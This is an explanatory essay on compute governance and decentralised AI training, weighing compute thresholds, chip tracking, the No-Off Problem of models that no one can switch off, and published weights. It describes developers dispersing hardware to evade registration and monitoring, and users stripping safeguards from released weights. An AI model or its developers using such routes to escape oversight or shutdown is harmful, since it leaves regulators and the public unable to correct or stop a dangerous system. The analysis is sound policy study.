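Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard case for compute governance in 2024. They argued that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because officials can detect large clusters, suppliers can refuse customers, regulators can count chips, and only a few companies make them. Hardly any of this was true of a Beowulf's PCs, which shops sold by the million.

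Kryś and colleagues say this argument still holds when hardware is dispersed, because a developer needs just as much computing. Leading companies can also adopt any useful method that a decentralised project invents, and they would keep their advantage in chips and expensive high-speed memory.

The case is much weaker for capabilities that have become cheap. Concentrated chip ownership helps officials supervise the leading companies, but hundreds of companies may now be able to afford a model that required a leader's budget a few years ago. Controlling those companies would require many more inspections and much more intrusive technology than watching a dozen large ones.

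Transformer's article took a similar view of the leading models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated, because dispersed data centres would still need huge chip orders and each would probably be too big to keep secret. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

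The DiLoCo-trained model Transformer cited as an example had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has seven times as many, but its training compute was about a thousandth of Grok 4's, so the conclusion about leading models still holds. The argument doesn't extend to every run a law might cover. At 40% of peak speed, a run at the EU's threshold takes about 4 megawatts of H100s for 100 days and is far less noticeable than a leading AI site.

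Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might reduce the need for large sites and new cables, because it needs less communication. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers might disperse their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

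### Whether compute thresholds will fail

Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay, accepts that a threshold was a reasonable way to make four or five leading companies talk to the government. He expects it to fail as a lasting basis for regulation because computing is getting cheaper and smaller models are improving. He says models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on some important tests within 18 months.

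He expects decentralised training to add to the problem because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it. Large companies want to combine their sites, universities and startups want to share scarce chips, and Chinese developers want to make better use of the chips they can get. He thinks progress is likely because so many people are working on it.

Ball thinks volunteers' home computers are unlikely ever to train leading models, and in 2024 he did not know whether a training run could combine different companies' data centres or different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since shown that independent owners can train one model together, though they all needed similar and very expensive servers.

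More broadly, he argues that governments should not assume they can control AI at all. He fears that strict rules would drive development underground, as drug laws did with the drug trade, and would prefer governments to build institutions that can cope with widely available AI. The history of supercomputer controls partly supports him, since American restrictions helped persuade Indian engineers to design their own parallel machines. But those machines were far behind the fastest American ones, and a delay can be valuable even if a ban eventually fails.

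Defenders of thresholds can also reply that a threshold is only used to identify which models deserve a closer look. Legislators can update it or combine it with other tests. A later version of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, so as computing prices fell, a model would have needed more computing to be covered. Like California's revenue test, a cost test protects small developers but misses capable models that are cheap to train.

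### Whether open participation would be safer

Some developers of decentralised training think it would reduce the risks of AI. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposes giving people who contribute computing power part-ownership of the resulting model. No participant could copy the whole model, so people could use it only through the network.

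Long argues that this would spread power beyond a few companies and countries. Developers would have less reason to race each other, because cooperating would give them access to a better model. Outsiders could examine the training data and methods, which companies usually keep secret. Changing the model's behaviour would need the community's agreement, because nobody could download the parameters.

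Long has a commercial interest in this because he works at Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B. His essay *Decentralized Training Looms* states the goal of building an "uncensored" competitor to the leading AI companies. A community that wants an uncensored model may not agree to strict safeguards. Participants with more chips would also have more influence, as Long concedes, so ownership might still end up with a few large investors.

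His estimate of the available computing is optimistic too. He points out that Bitcoin used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that 350,000 H100s would use. But Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, and a single AI site now has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The comparison shows that payments can attract a lot of hardware, but it doesn't show that they would attract enough AI chips.

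Long himself identifies the most serious danger, which he calls the No-Off Problem. A company can switch off its own data centre, but a decentralised model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed connected. If it earned them money, many would be reluctant to leave, and others might join. Outsiders might be able to disrupt a dangerous training run by contributing bad work, but this would help less as the network got better at checking contributions. Governments might then have to disconnect the communications equipment.

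Long still thinks the benefits outweigh this risk. That depends partly on whether secrecy and concentrated power are more dangerous than a model nobody can stop, and his paper contains no measurements that could settle the question. Public training data would help outside researchers in either case, and a company could publish its data without giving up the ability to switch its model off.

### The objection from published weights

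Chip tracking and compute thresholds can't stop people from using a model once its developer has published its weights (the model's parameters). For cybersecurity work, the best downloadable model is only months behind the best closed ones, while the largest decentralised training runs are years behind. For most people, downloading published weights is therefore a much faster way to get advanced AI than joining a training network.

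Kryś and colleagues reply that someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them on a large scale. Running thousands of copies takes many specialised chips, usually in data centres that governments can find. A criminal group that wanted to run many AI agents at once would have to buy or rent those chips.

This reply is less convincing when one copy of a model is enough. A small business could afford the Mac Studio that can run DeepSeek-R1, though it is expensive for a household. Someone who needs expert help with a single dangerous task may not need a data centre, and tracking advanced AI chips would not reveal what that person was doing.

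Rules on training can still matter before a model's weights are published, because the developer has to train the model first. The EU's duties for models above its threshold apply whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. After release, however, users can remove safeguards.

In 2024, Long predicted that companies would stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Z.ai was still doing so in 2026 with GLM-5.3. Kryś and colleagues expect that if companies do stop, decentralised training will become a more important source of models that anyone can use.
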